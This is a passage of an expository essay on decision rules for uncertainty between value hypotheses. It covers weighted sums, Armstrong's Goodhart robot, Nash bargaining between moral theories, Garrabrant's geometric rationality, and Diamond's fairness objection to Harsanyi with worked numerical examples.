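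We can state a general condition by plotting each option as a point, with its utility under H on one axis and under K on the other. Lotteries over the options fill the convex hull of these points. An agent with positive weights can choose an option only if it lies on the hull's upper boundary, where no lottery is at least as good under both hypotheses and better under one. This is because a lottery's score is an average of the scores of the options in it, so if a lottery scores higher than some option, at least one of the options in the lottery does too. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling computation for drones, gives a short proof of this kind.

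An option on this boundary can still lose at particular weights, as (0.55, 0.55) does at 0.6 and 0.4. If there are finitely many options, though, each one on the boundary is best at *some* positive weights. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes an interface for optimisation with several objectives, uses the standard term "supported" for such options. An option like (0.4, 0.4) is unsupported because no weights make it best, even though neither extreme is better for both hypotheses. This option is the earlier outcome M, and strong Pareto already requires the agent to prefer a coin toss between the extremes, although engineers often treat the weighted sum's inability to select unsupported options as a shortcoming.

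Concavity changes the shape of the same boundary. If the agent divides a budget between two hypotheses with linear utilities, the available utility pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With square-root utilities, they form a quarter of a circle, which bulges outwards, so each point on it maximises the weighted sum for some weights. If returns increase, as when a project achieves little until it has most of the money, the curve bends inwards. With utilities of x² and (1 − x)², an even split gives each hypothesis a utility of only 0.25, and the agent always prefers to give one hypothesis the whole budget.

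When the options lie on a straight line, the agent can compromise only if they are exactly tied. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives an example in which equal weights make every point on the line equally good and any other weights make one end the best. With tied options, an agent may split the budget but has no reason to, and the slightest change in its weights sends all the money to one cause. With square-root utilities, by contrast, raising H's weight from 0.6 to 0.61 raises the share for H's cause only from 0.692 to 0.710.

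An agent may therefore gain more from looking for better options than from refining its weights. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent that is unsure how to weigh two values and investigates its options instead. If it finds an option that is at least as good as every other on both values, and better than all of them on at least one, it can choose that option without knowing the weights.

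Such options may be rare. Forethought uses "hybrid goods" for things that serve two views at once, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But it expects little gain from compromise between views that are linear in resources, because the best use of resources under each view is probably very specific. For example, two people who both value worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

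### Armstrong's robot

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that it can be perfectly reasonable for an agent to give everything to a slightly more probable hypothesis. In AI safety, this looks like a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a poor guide once someone optimises for it.

In his example, a robot stands between two squares and can move one square each turn. It has 50.1% credence in a reward function that gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and 49.9% credence in one that gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

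Armstrong claims that this policy is justified, in a sense, even by the right-hand reward function. Someone who cares only about turns on the right square may not yet know which function the robot will find more probable. If both are equally likely to turn out more probable, a robot that goes to the corresponding square and stays there has an even chance of spending nearly all its time on the right. A robot that walks back and forth without pausing spends half its time in the middle and only a quarter on the right. Longer stays at each end reduce the time lost in the middle but never eliminate it. This person would therefore want the robot to choose one square, but would change their mind on learning that it was going to choose the left.

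This argument supports choosing one square, but not necessarily the more probable one. Armstrong notes that following the less probable function, or picking one at random, would be just as good by this argument. The reason to go left comes from the robot's credences. The argument also assumes that the right-hand function had a fair chance of being the favourite. Armstrong thinks this assumption is often false in practice, because the reward function we really want is likely to be complicated, and a learning process that favours simplicity will give it too low a probability.

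He then adds mild diminishing returns. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). With natural logarithms, this is about 0.30 after 10 turns, 0.13 after 1,000 and 0.07 after a million. If the robot also discounts future rewards, its best policy is to return to both squares infinitely often, as long as both functions have nonzero probability.

This compromise can be very uneven. Ignoring the time it takes to cross, the robot should always choose the square where the next reward, multiplied by its credence, is larger. With credences of 50.1% for the left and 49.9% for the right, it spends about 1,030 turns on the left for the first 1,000 on the right. At 60% and 40%, it spends about 1,650 turns on the left for the first 100 on the right, and about 1.6 million for the first 10,000. The left square's share rises from 94% to over 99% because the logarithm grows so slowly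 that the utilities become more nearly linear.

Armstrong also considers gains from trade. If the robot can reach a square worth 0.7 under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand one, it should go there and stay, because that square scores about 0.6, compared with 0.501 for the left square. It should also go to a square worth 1.5 under the left-hand function and −0.1 under the right-hand one, which scores about 0.7. An agent that maximises the weighted sum will therefore accept an outcome that is bad under a hypothesis with almost half the credence, if the outcome is good enough under the other hypothesis.

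Armstrong concludes that we shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

- The agent averages over all the reward functions instead of following the most probable one.
- The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and its probability isn't unfairly low.
- The functions are on comparable scales.
- If our ideal preferences have diminishing returns, the candidates include this.

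He considers the second condition the hardest to ensure. Armstrong agreed with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, that the argument applies only when the agent can't learn more about the true reward function, and that optimising its current best guess is almost always worse if it can.

### What if we don't know how fast returns diminish?

A reader of *When Goodharting is optimal* raised a problem with the fourth condition. The rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and getting it wrong could produce a milder version of the original problem. If the agent averages over several possible rates, the functions that diminish most slowly will probably dominate. Armstrong replied that we should rescale the functions so that these don't dominate.

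We can test both points on the earlier budget of 100. Suppose the agent is sure of its weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but thinks each hypothesis is equally likely to have linear or square-root utility. K's cause then gets 0.8% of the money, compared with 31% if the agent were sure that both utilities were square-root. At 100 units, linear utility is ten times as large as square-root utility, so it dominates the average. If we rescale every function to run from 0 to 1 over the budget, K's cause gets about 15%.

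Armstrong's reply therefore works in this example, but it brings back the problem that range scaling depends on which options we count. An agent that expects to control a galaxy may divide 100 units differently from one that expects to control only those 100.

### Building caution into the hypotheses

According to Armstrong, we fear extreme outcomes because our real preferences aren't linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Forethought's companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, similarly treats the value of the future as a product of many factors. If each of ten factors is at 90% of its ideal level, the product is only about 35% of its ideal value.

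A product like this is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem if it is part of a hypothesis about what is good. Suppose an agent has 48% credence that only friendship matters, 32% that only fun matters, and 20% that each is worthless without the other. It devotes a share f of its resources to friendship and the rest to fun. The first two hypotheses are linear, and the third assigns a value of 4f(1 − f), which is 1 for an even split and 0 at either extreme. If all three are on the same scale, the score is

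0.48f + 0.32(1 − f) + 0.2 × 4f(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.6. Without the third hypothesis, the agent would devote everything to friendship. A 20% credence that both goods are necessary is enough to produce a 60:40 split.

Uncertainty about values doesn't have this effect by itself. *All I know is Goodhart*, another of Armstrong's posts, describes a factory that counts straight pieces of metal when its owner wants nails. Suppose the agent knows only that the count is off by some error, which it thinks is equally likely to be positive or negative. The errors cancel when it averages, so it produces as many pieces as it can, just as it would if it had no doubts. It becomes more careful only if it also knows that maximising the count tends to make things worse by the true standard.

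Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that averaging over possible objectives doesn't fully solve the problem. He also withdraws his earlier claim that it solves the simplest form, in which the measure differs from the true goal by random error.

Armstrong returned to the question in 2021 in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, which compares averaging with a more cautious rule that judges each option by whichever candidate utility function gives it the lowest value. An agent following the cautious rule ignores trade-offs, so it can sacrifice any amount of other goods for a tiny chance of improving the worst one. Armstrong argues that anyone with a good reason for caution can state it as a fact about what is valuable, such as how bad it would be to lose all conscious life, and include it in the functions being averaged. The agent can then weigh that danger against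 other gains.

A commenter replied with the case of a driver crossing a minefield. If an opponent has placed the mines to do the most damage, and the driver can't predict where, it makes sense to plan for the worst arrangement. This reasoning applies to uncertainty about values only if someone is choosing the true values to thwart the agent.

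## Can the rule of combination itself produce compromise?

An agent that maximises a weighted sum compromises only when the hypotheses' own utilities, or the options available, make a compromise score highest. We could instead build compromise into the combination rule by using a curved one, such as a sum of square roots. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any such rule breaks one of his premises, and which one depends on where in the calculation the agent applies the curve.

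### Before or after the coin lands

An agent could add the square roots of the parties' utilities ex post, by scoring each final outcome and then averaging the scores, weighted by probability. With the earlier outcomes A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and M (0.4, 0.4), M scores √0.4 + √0.4 ≈ 1.26. A and B score 1 each, so a coin toss between them also scores 1. The agent picks M, although the toss gives each party an expected utility of 0.5 and M gives each only 0.4.

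This agent satisfies all four VNM axioms, because it maximises the expected value of a number assigned to each outcome, but it violates the Pareto condition. In effect, it adds the utilities of two imaginary parties who are more cautious than the real ones. Party 1 is actually indifferent between M and a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D, which is worth nothing to anyone. The agent treats party 1 as if it would need a 63% chance of A to be indifferent.

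The agent can also apply the square root ex ante, to each party's expected utility. The toss then scores √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41, M scores 1.26, and A and B still score 1. The agent picks the toss, as both parties would want, and it never ranks one lottery below another that every party likes less. But the agent violates independence, because it ranks a mixture of two equally good outcomes above both of them.

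An agent that reapplies its rule after each toss will keep tossing the coin and never act on the result. If the coin comes up A, for example, A scores 1 and a fresh toss scores 1.41, so the agent tosses again. It will even accept worse odds. Suppose that after the first toss it can swap the result for a gamble with a 30% chance of A, a 30% chance of B and a 40% chance of D. The gamble scores 2√0.3, or about 1.10, so the agent swaps however the coin landed. Calculated before the first toss, this lowers each party's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.3. The two choices together leave both parties worse off, even though neither went against a unanimous preference when the agent made it.

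An agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Its choice between A and another toss will then depend on whether A came from an earlier toss, as well as on what happens next.

The two versions also treat a divided budget differently. If both parties' utilities are linear in money, an even split gives each a utility of 0.5 for certain. The ex post rule scores the split at 1.41 and a coin toss for the whole budget at 1, while the ex ante rule scores both at 1.41. So someone who prefers dividing the money to tossing a coin for it needs the ex post version and has to override the parties' indifference between the two. The best-known proposals for curved rules are all ex ante.

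### Nash's bargain

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two people should agree on when they can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He set each person's utility to zero at the outcome where they fail to cooperate, now called the disagreement point. Since they can agree to a lottery, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

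Nash required that no achievable point be better for both people than the solution. If the set of achievable points is symmetric between the two people, their gains should be equal. If the set shrinks but still contains the solution, the solution should stay the same. And because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, the solution can't depend on it. The only rule that satisfies these conditions is to maximise the product of the two gains.

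We choose the units so that the point with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No achievable point then has utilities that sum to more than 2, because the line from (1, 1) to such a point would pass through achievable points with a product above 1. We can therefore enclose the whole set in a square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side along the line where the utilities add up to 2. Within the square, (1, 1) is the only point that gives equal gains and can't be improved for both, so it is the solution for the square. Since it also belongs to the original set, it is the solution for that set too.

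The product is attractive because nobody has to compare one person's unit of utility with the other's. Multiplying one person's utilities by 100 multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the order unchanged. But the product depends on each person's zero, here the disagreement point. Suppose two parties with linear utilities divide a budget of 1, and party 1 gets x. The product x(1 − x) is highest at an even split. If the disagreement point were 1 unit worse for party 2, the product would be x(2 − x), which is highest when party 1 gets everything. A weighted sum requires comparable units, but moving the zeros doesn't change its ranking.

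For people, the zero is something real, because it is what each of them has if they walk away. People also have to consent to the rule, which favours a bargain. Two investors with linear utilities would be unlikely to pool their money under a rule that spends all of it on one of them. But bargaining rules violate independence, as does any ex ante rule that isn't a weighted sum. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) finds that we can't interpret the Nash solution as the favourite option of anyone who satisfies the VNM axioms. The same is true of its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

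### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's rule to value hypotheses. The agent maximises

(E[u₁] − d₁)^p₁ × … × (E[uₙ] − dₙ)^pₙ,

where pᵢ is its credence in hypothesis i and dᵢ is the utility of the disagreement point under that hypothesis. This is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the expected gains, so the curve comes in ex ante.

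If the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, utilities are linear, and the disagreement point is zero for both causes, then giving a share x to the first cause scores x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4. This is highest at x = 0.6, so the agent splits its money in proportion to its credences. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who defend a bargaining approach of their own, wanted this result for Jane. The rule also avoids My Favourite Theory's problem with subdivided hypotheses, because when a hypothesis is split into two identical copies, their exponents add up to the original one.

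It also offers some protection against fanaticism. In the earlier case of H and K, with credences of 90% and 10%, multiplying K's utilities by 100 made the weighted sum favor K's choice. Here the same change multiplies every option's score by 100^0.1, about 1.58, so the ranking stays the same. If the agent is dividing a budget, K's cause gets 10% of it either way.

This protection depends on the disagreement point. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in H and 1% in K and must choose between two options or a lottery over them. Measured from the disagreement point, the first option is worth 1,000 under H and 0 under K, and the second is worth 995 under H and 1 under K. The product is highest when the agent takes the second option for certain, which is the best outcome under K, even though K has only 1% credence. A weighted sum of the same numbers favours the first option by a wide margin. H has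 a weak bargaining position because the disagreement point is so much worse under H than either option.

Actual negotiators can find out what happens if talks fail (the disagreement point), but moral theories don't negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for this point, including doing nothing, the worst available result under each theory, and following a theory picked at random in proportion to credence. They see no fact that settles which candidate is right.

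If the disagreement point is set by the worst available result under each view, an option that would never be chosen can change the decision. In one of their examples, Abdullah is awarding a grant and is unsure whether animals have moral status. Cash transfers are worth 10 whether or not animals count. Eradicating a disease is worth 15 if they count and 9 if they don't, and leaflets promoting veganism are worth 20 and 0. If his credences are equal, the disagreement point is (10, 0), and disease eradication wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, against 0 for the others. Adding a proposal for cruel and useless research on rats, worth −50 and 0, lowers the disagreement point to (−50, 0). Cash transfers then score 60 × 10 = 600 and disease eradication scores 65 × 9 = 585, so Abdullah switches to cash transfers.

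A weighted sum with range scaling makes the same switch. Both bargaining and the sum can avoid it by ignoring any option that is worse than another under at least one theory and better under none, so the switch is not a reason to prefer either rule.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's strongest objection is that the bargain isn't cautious in the way that makes it seem appealing. It ranks splitting the money 60:40 exactly as high as tossing a weighted coin for all of it, and they doubt that people who want to split would be just as content with the coin. More generally, the rule is cautious only about which theory is right. An action that will turn out either very well or very badly according to every theory can score as well as one that is safe according to all of them. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better, and think the most plausible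 reason to disagree is that the bargain resists fanaticism.

### Garrabrant's geometric average

A bolder way to defend the product is to accept that it violates independence. Garrabrant's series of blog posts, *Geometric Rationality* (2022), groups together techniques that maximise a geometric average, in which we raise each number to the power of its weight and multiply the results. These techniques include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting. In Kelly betting, you stake the share of your money that maximises the expected logarithm of your wealth.

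The argument resembles Harsanyi's impartial observer argument. As *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains, Garrabrant imagines an agent that doesn't know which of the parties it is. This agent takes the geometric average of the parties' expected utilities, whereas Harsanyi's observer takes the ordinary average. If any party with positive weight gets nothing, the geometric average is zero, so no gain for another party can make up for it.

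Garrabrant illustrates the conflict with independence by describing a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. They have an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which Bob would love. The following utilities fit the story.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 7.4 | 17.8 |
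| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

If Boston and Atlanta are the only options, the couple choose Boston. When they plan for the job offer, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already gains so much in expectation from the chance of California. The independence axiom rules out this reversal because both plans include the same 80% chance of California. The couple's reason for switching is fairness, which is also the most familiar reason for rejecting the axiom.

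Suppose the offer falls through, and they can then switch to Boston for a small fee. If they treat this as a new decision, Boston's 6 beats Atlanta's 4 and they pay. They end up in Boston with less money than if they had planned to go there all along. Garrabrant argues that they shouldn't treat it as new, but should carry out the plan they agreed on, which was fair across both possibilities. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* makes the same point about mixed strategies, in which an agent lets chance select its action. To avoid such losses, the agent has to keep track of which mixture it is carrying out.

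This makes the couple consistent, but it is hard on Bob, who loses Boston because of an opportunity that didn't work out. It also makes the decision depend on how far back they look. They should move to Boston if they start from the day after the rejection, but to Atlanta if they start from the week before. Garrabrant would have them follow the earlier plan even if they never made it, as long as they would have made it if they had thought about it. A couple who add their utilities don't face this question, because they would choose the same fallback city before the rejection as after it.

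### Reading weights off a bargain

Bargaining and adding differ less for a single decision. An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative, including lotteries, is better for one party without being worse for another. We have seen that, with finitely many options, each Pareto-optimal option has the highest weighted sum of utilities for some choice of weights. The blog post *A fungibility theorem* states this for any convex set of achievable expected utilities, with nonnegative weights. Because the set is convex, we can draw a straight line through a Pareto-optimal point with the whole set on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

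In a Nash bargain, party i's weight is pᵢ/gᵢ, where gᵢ is its gain. A small change in the gains changes Σ pᵢ log gᵢ by about Σ (pᵢ/gᵢ) × (the change in gᵢ). At the best point, no available change makes this positive, so the bargain also maximises the sum of gains with these weights. If two people have equal pᵢ, their weights are proportional to 1/gᵢ. Each further unit counts for less as a party gains more, which is how the product keeps one party from dominating.

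In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack each own several objects that they can swap, but they have no money. In the bargain that maximizes the product of their utility gains, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The weights are 1/12 and 1/5, so each unit of utility for Jack counts 2.4 times as much as a unit for Bill.

| Item | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Jack's value × 2.4 | Who ends up with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
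| Book | 2 | 4 | 9.6 | Jack |
| Whip | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | Jack |
| Ball | 2 | 1 | 2.4 | Jack |
| Bat | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | Jack |
| Box | 4 | 1 | 2.4 | Bill |
| Pen | 10 | 1 | 2.4 | Bill |
| Toy | 4 | 1 | 2.4 | Bill |
| Knife | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | Bill |
| Hat | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | Jack |

Each item goes to the person whose weighted value for it is higher. Someone who knew only the figure 2.4 could reproduce the whole bargain by addition.

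The weights are less informative when the options lie on a straight line. In the 60:40 split, the gains and the exponents are both 0.6 and 0.4, so the two weights are equal. Every division of the budget then gives the same weighted sum, so the sum provides no reason to choose the compromise.

### When the menu changes

Suppose Jack's pen is no longer on offer. The largest product now comes from a bargain in which each man gains 4.5. For example, Bill can trade the book, the whip and a 75% chance of the bat for the toy and the knife. The weights are now equal, and Bill keeps the ball. Both men value the ball the same as before, but Jack gets it only when the pen is on offer. With fixed weights, the ball would go to the same person in both cases.

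Wei Dai objected in the comments on *A fungibility theorem* that a procedure can select a Pareto-optimal option from every menu without maximising any single weighted sum, because each menu may need different weights. He added that if we have to work out the bargain before we can find the weights, we have already made the decision, and the weighted sum only reproduces it.

Bargaining separately over each menu can have drawbacks. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and to common-sense morality. She has two unrelated decisions to make: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people.

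| | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she bargains over each decision separately, with the worst result as the disagreement point, she tosses a fair coin for each, and her expected utility is 0 under both theories. If she bargains over the two together, she lets two people die and gives to extinction prevention, which has a utility of 9 under both. An equally weighted sum recommends these same choices even when she takes the decisions one at a time, because each choice loses 1 unit under one theory and gains 19 under the other. The sum gives this result only if the scales stay fixed. If she rescaled both theories to run from 0 to 1 for each decision, the options would tie in both decisions.

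*A fungibility theorem*'s author replied to Wei Dai along these lines. An agent can choose a policy in advance for every menu it might face, which turns all its decisions into one. Policies can be mixed at random, so their expected utilities form a convex set, and a Pareto-optimal policy maximises one weighted sum across all the menus. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) proves a precise result of this kind for rules that select an option once each option's value to each party is known. Such a rule is Pareto efficient, judged before anyone has this information, if and only if it always maximises a weighted sum with the same weights.

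Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) reaches a similar conclusion from a condition on timing. Roughly, if chance will decide which of two menus is available, the choice made beforehand should match the mixture of the choices made afterwards. Together with Pareto optimality, this linearity condition implies a weighted sum. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that in the two-person case, the only rules that qualify are weighted sums that break ties in an egalitarian way, so some compromise remains when options have equal sums.

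A weaker linearity condition lets the weights vary. According to *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, replacing Nash's condition about shrinking sets with this one, while keeping his other conditions, leads to the relative utilitarian solution. This solution is the same as range scaling, so its weights still change with the menu.

Defenders of the product can fairly object that when people report their own utilities to a rule that adds them with fixed weights, they can gain by exaggerating. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* notes that people can manipulate a plain sum just by declaring their utilities on a larger scale, whereas rescaling doesn't affect a Nash bargain. Value hypotheses don't report anything, so an agent weighing them doesn't need this protection.

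Such an agent could bargain once between its hypotheses, over all the decisions it expects to face, and then keep the resulting weights. It would satisfy independence from then on, and it would have taken every hypothesis into account when setting the weights. But as Wei Dai pointed out, the weights would depend on the agent's starting beliefs, and *A fungibility theorem* concedes that it isn't clear whether an agent should use its present beliefs or its earlier ones. If Jenny bargains when she expects to make many decisions about charity and few about killing, she will use different weights for both than if she had bargained a year earlier with different expectations.

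## Is it wrong to ignore whether each party had a fair chance?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond published a two-page comment on Harsanyi's theorem that people still argue about. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate Diamond's point with a hospital that has one donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital can give the kidney to Ann outright or toss a fair coin for it. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob what Diamond called a "fair shake".

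Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, sets out the expected utilities in a table like this one.

| | Ann gets it | Bob gets it | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No weighted sum ranks the coin toss strictly first. With equal weights, every policy scores 1, so the hospital has no reason to toss a coin. If either Ann or Bob has a larger weight, giving that person the kidney outright scores higher than the toss.

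Independence is the condition that makes the coin toss no better than giving Ann the kidney outright. Giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good. If each option is mixed, half and half, with giving it to Ann, the first mixture is Ann getting the kidney and the second is the coin toss, so independence requires these to be equally good too. The Pareto conditions don't apply here because the parties disagree. Ann would rather have the kidney outright, while Bob would rather toss. Diamond, and later Amartya Sen, allowed that a person choosing for themselves might obey independence, but denied that a society has to.

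Some of the appeal of lotteries has nothing to do with this dispute. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge thought the crew should have drawn lots, partly because a draw guards against partiality and oppression. A lottery also saves a hospital from having to rank patients by age, family or contribution to society. But these are good consequences of using lotteries, and we can include them in a weighted sum like any others. To test Diamond's objection, we have to assume that the hospital is honest, that nobody will feel resentful, and that the two claims really are equal, and then ask whether the toss is still better. Harsanyi thought it wasn't. As Segal summarises his view, the toss doesn't produce an equal allocation, since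 one patient still ends up with the kidney and the other with nothing.

### Putting a taste for lotteries in place of independence

Epstein and Segal take Diamond's side and work out what the combined preference looks like without independence. They keep the rest of Harsanyi's framework. Each person satisfies the VNM axioms, and the combined preference is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies strong Pareto. They then add two conditions:

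- *Mixture symmetry.* If two lotteries are equally good, it doesn't matter which of them has the larger share in a mixture. A ⅔ chance of the first and a ⅓ chance of the second is as good as the reverse.
- *Randomisation preference.* If two lotteries are equally good, but one person strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second, a fair coin toss between them is strictly better than either.

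Independence implies mixture symmetry, because it makes both mixtures exactly as good as the original lotteries, but mixture symmetry is much weaker. The argument for mixture symmetry is that preferring the coin biased towards Ann would contradict the judgment that her claim and Bob's balance. Together, the two conditions make the fair toss better than every biased one.

A similar condition for three equally good lotteries would be too strong. It would let us swap the shares of the first two, leaving the third alone, without making the mixture better or worse. Suppose the first lottery gives Ann the kidney for certain, and the second and third both give it to Bob. With shares of one half, zero and one half, the mixture is the fair toss. Swapping the first two shares gives Bob the kidney for certain, so the toss would again be no better than simply giving it to him. Epstein and Segal reject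 the three-lottery condition because the third lottery can destroy the symmetry between the other two.

Their theorem states that the conditions hold exactly when the combined preference ranks lotteries by a quadratic function,

W = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ,

where uᵢ is now party i's *expected* utility, and W is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. The last condition means that if two different sets of expected utilities are equally good, their average is better than either. In the terms of the previous section, this is a curved rule applied ex ante.

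A quadratic function W satisfies mixture symmetry because, as the probability moves from one lottery to the other, the parties' expected utilities move along a straight line and W traces a parabola. If the two ends are equally high, the parabola is symmetrical about the middle, so swapping the two lotteries' shares in a mixture leaves its score unchanged. A sum of square roots fails this test. It gives the utility pairs (4, 0) and (1, 1) the same score, 2, but a mixture with a ⅔ share of the first scores 2.31, and one with a ⅓ share scores 2.23. The product of two parties' utilities is quadratic and passes, but the product of three is cubic and fails, so mixture symmetry allows a Nash bargain between two equals but not between three. An intuition about coins is weak support for that distinction. Epstein and Segal note that any strictly quasi-concave function would express a concern for fair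 chances, and that only mixture symmetry narrows the choice to quadratic ones.

### How much is the toss worth?

Epstein and Segal describe a family of these functions with a single parameter λ, which runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For two people with positive utilities, it is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂.

At λ = 0 this is twice the product. As λ approaches 1 it approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which gives the same ranking as the plain sum. Up to a positive constant factor, each member of the family equals the square of the average utility minus K times the variance of the utilities, where K shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1. So λ controls how much the planner minds a spread in people's expected utilities. Like the Nash product, and unlike the sum, this family depends on where each person's zero of utility is set.

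In the kidney case, giving Ann the kidney outright scores λ and the toss scores (1 + λ)/2. A planner who strictly prefers the toss will also accept some risk that holding it ruins the kidney. If the kidney survives with probability t, the toss scores t²(1 + λ)/2, so the largest risk the planner would accept is the one that lowers this score to λ.

| λ | Outright | Toss | Largest acceptable risk of ruin |
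|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 57% |

With λ = 0.5, a hospital could knowingly waste 18 of every 100 kidneys to keep its draws fair. Few of Diamond's supporters would want that, but if preferences are continuous, anyone who strictly prefers the toss must accept *some* loss of this kind. Someone who favours the toss only when it causes no loss is using it to break ties, which a weighted sum already allows.

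### Equal chances and equal results

The planner in this theory cares about differences in people's chances, which are distinct from differences in their results. The table gives scores for three arrangements under the plain average and two rules based on square roots. In the first arrangement, a coin flip determines whether Ann and Bob both receive a benefit worth 1 or neither does. In the second, a coin flip determines which of them receives it. In the third, Ann receives it for certain.

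| | Average | Curve applied to expected utilities | Curve applied to each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither, by coin | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| One of them, by coin | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Ann outright | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last column scores each outcome by the utility level that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those scores over the coin toss. Under this rule, unequal results lower the score, but Diamond's toss adds nothing. In the middle column, the toss raises the score, but the first two arrangements score the same, as Pareto indifference requires.

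Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, study both kinds of rule in the setting of Harsanyi's impartial observer. They prove that with three or more people, and under mild conditions on how varied their preferences are, only utilitarian rules belong to both families. Utilitarian rules reflect neither concern, so someone who has both concerns needs a rule outside at least one of the families.

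### Would the planner toss forever?

In his 1975 reply to Diamond, Harsanyi argued, among other things, that a planner who likes the toss will never act on its result. As we saw, this is true of curved ex ante rules if the planner applies them again after each toss.

Epstein and Segal answer that the planner shouldn't judge the situation afresh after the coin toss. Ann and Bob had equal claims before it, but once Ann has won a fair draw, Bob has had his chance. Tossing again whenever Ann wins the first toss would give her a 25% chance overall and Bob 75%, instead of the original even chances.

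They make this precise by changing the planner's weights. Suppose that at the first stage there was a probability α of ending up with some lottery q, and that this didn't happen. The planner now ranks what remains as if q were still there in the background with its original probability. The new ranking is again quadratic, with the same aᵢⱼ, and with each bᵢ replaced by

bᵢ* = [bᵢ + 2α Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ(q)] / (1 − α).

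The rule is easier to follow in their example with two goods. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The planner maximises the product of their expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7, and the product is 49.

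Suppose person 1 wins the health. If the planner keeps to the plan, the utilities are 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to person 2 instead makes the utilities 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A planner who reapplies the original formula will therefore abandon the plan. If the planner does this however the coin lands, each person's expected utility falls to 6.5.

The updated formula takes account of what would have happened if person 2 had won, when the utilities would have been 2 and 12. It is

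W* = u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂.

Keeping to the plan now scores 24 + 144 + 4 = 172, and switching scores 30 + 120 + 6 = 156, so the planner pays out the money as promised. The winner of the toss has the larger extra weight because the loser would have done better under the outcome that didn't happen.

This refutes the objection that the planner can never act, but it has the same drawback as in the case of Garrabrant's couple, because what the planner should do now depends on chances that have already passed. Epstein and Segal think that we should want a society to respect the process, and that a government that kept re-running its draws would lose all credibility. Their argument is persuasive for public lotteries.

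### Hasn't nature already tossed the coin?

Harsanyi's other argument is that artificial lotteries are unnecessary. People's talents, health and place in the queue already depend on chance, and he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". On this view, tossing a coin to decide who gets a kidney adds no more fairness than reshuffling everybody's genes at random would.

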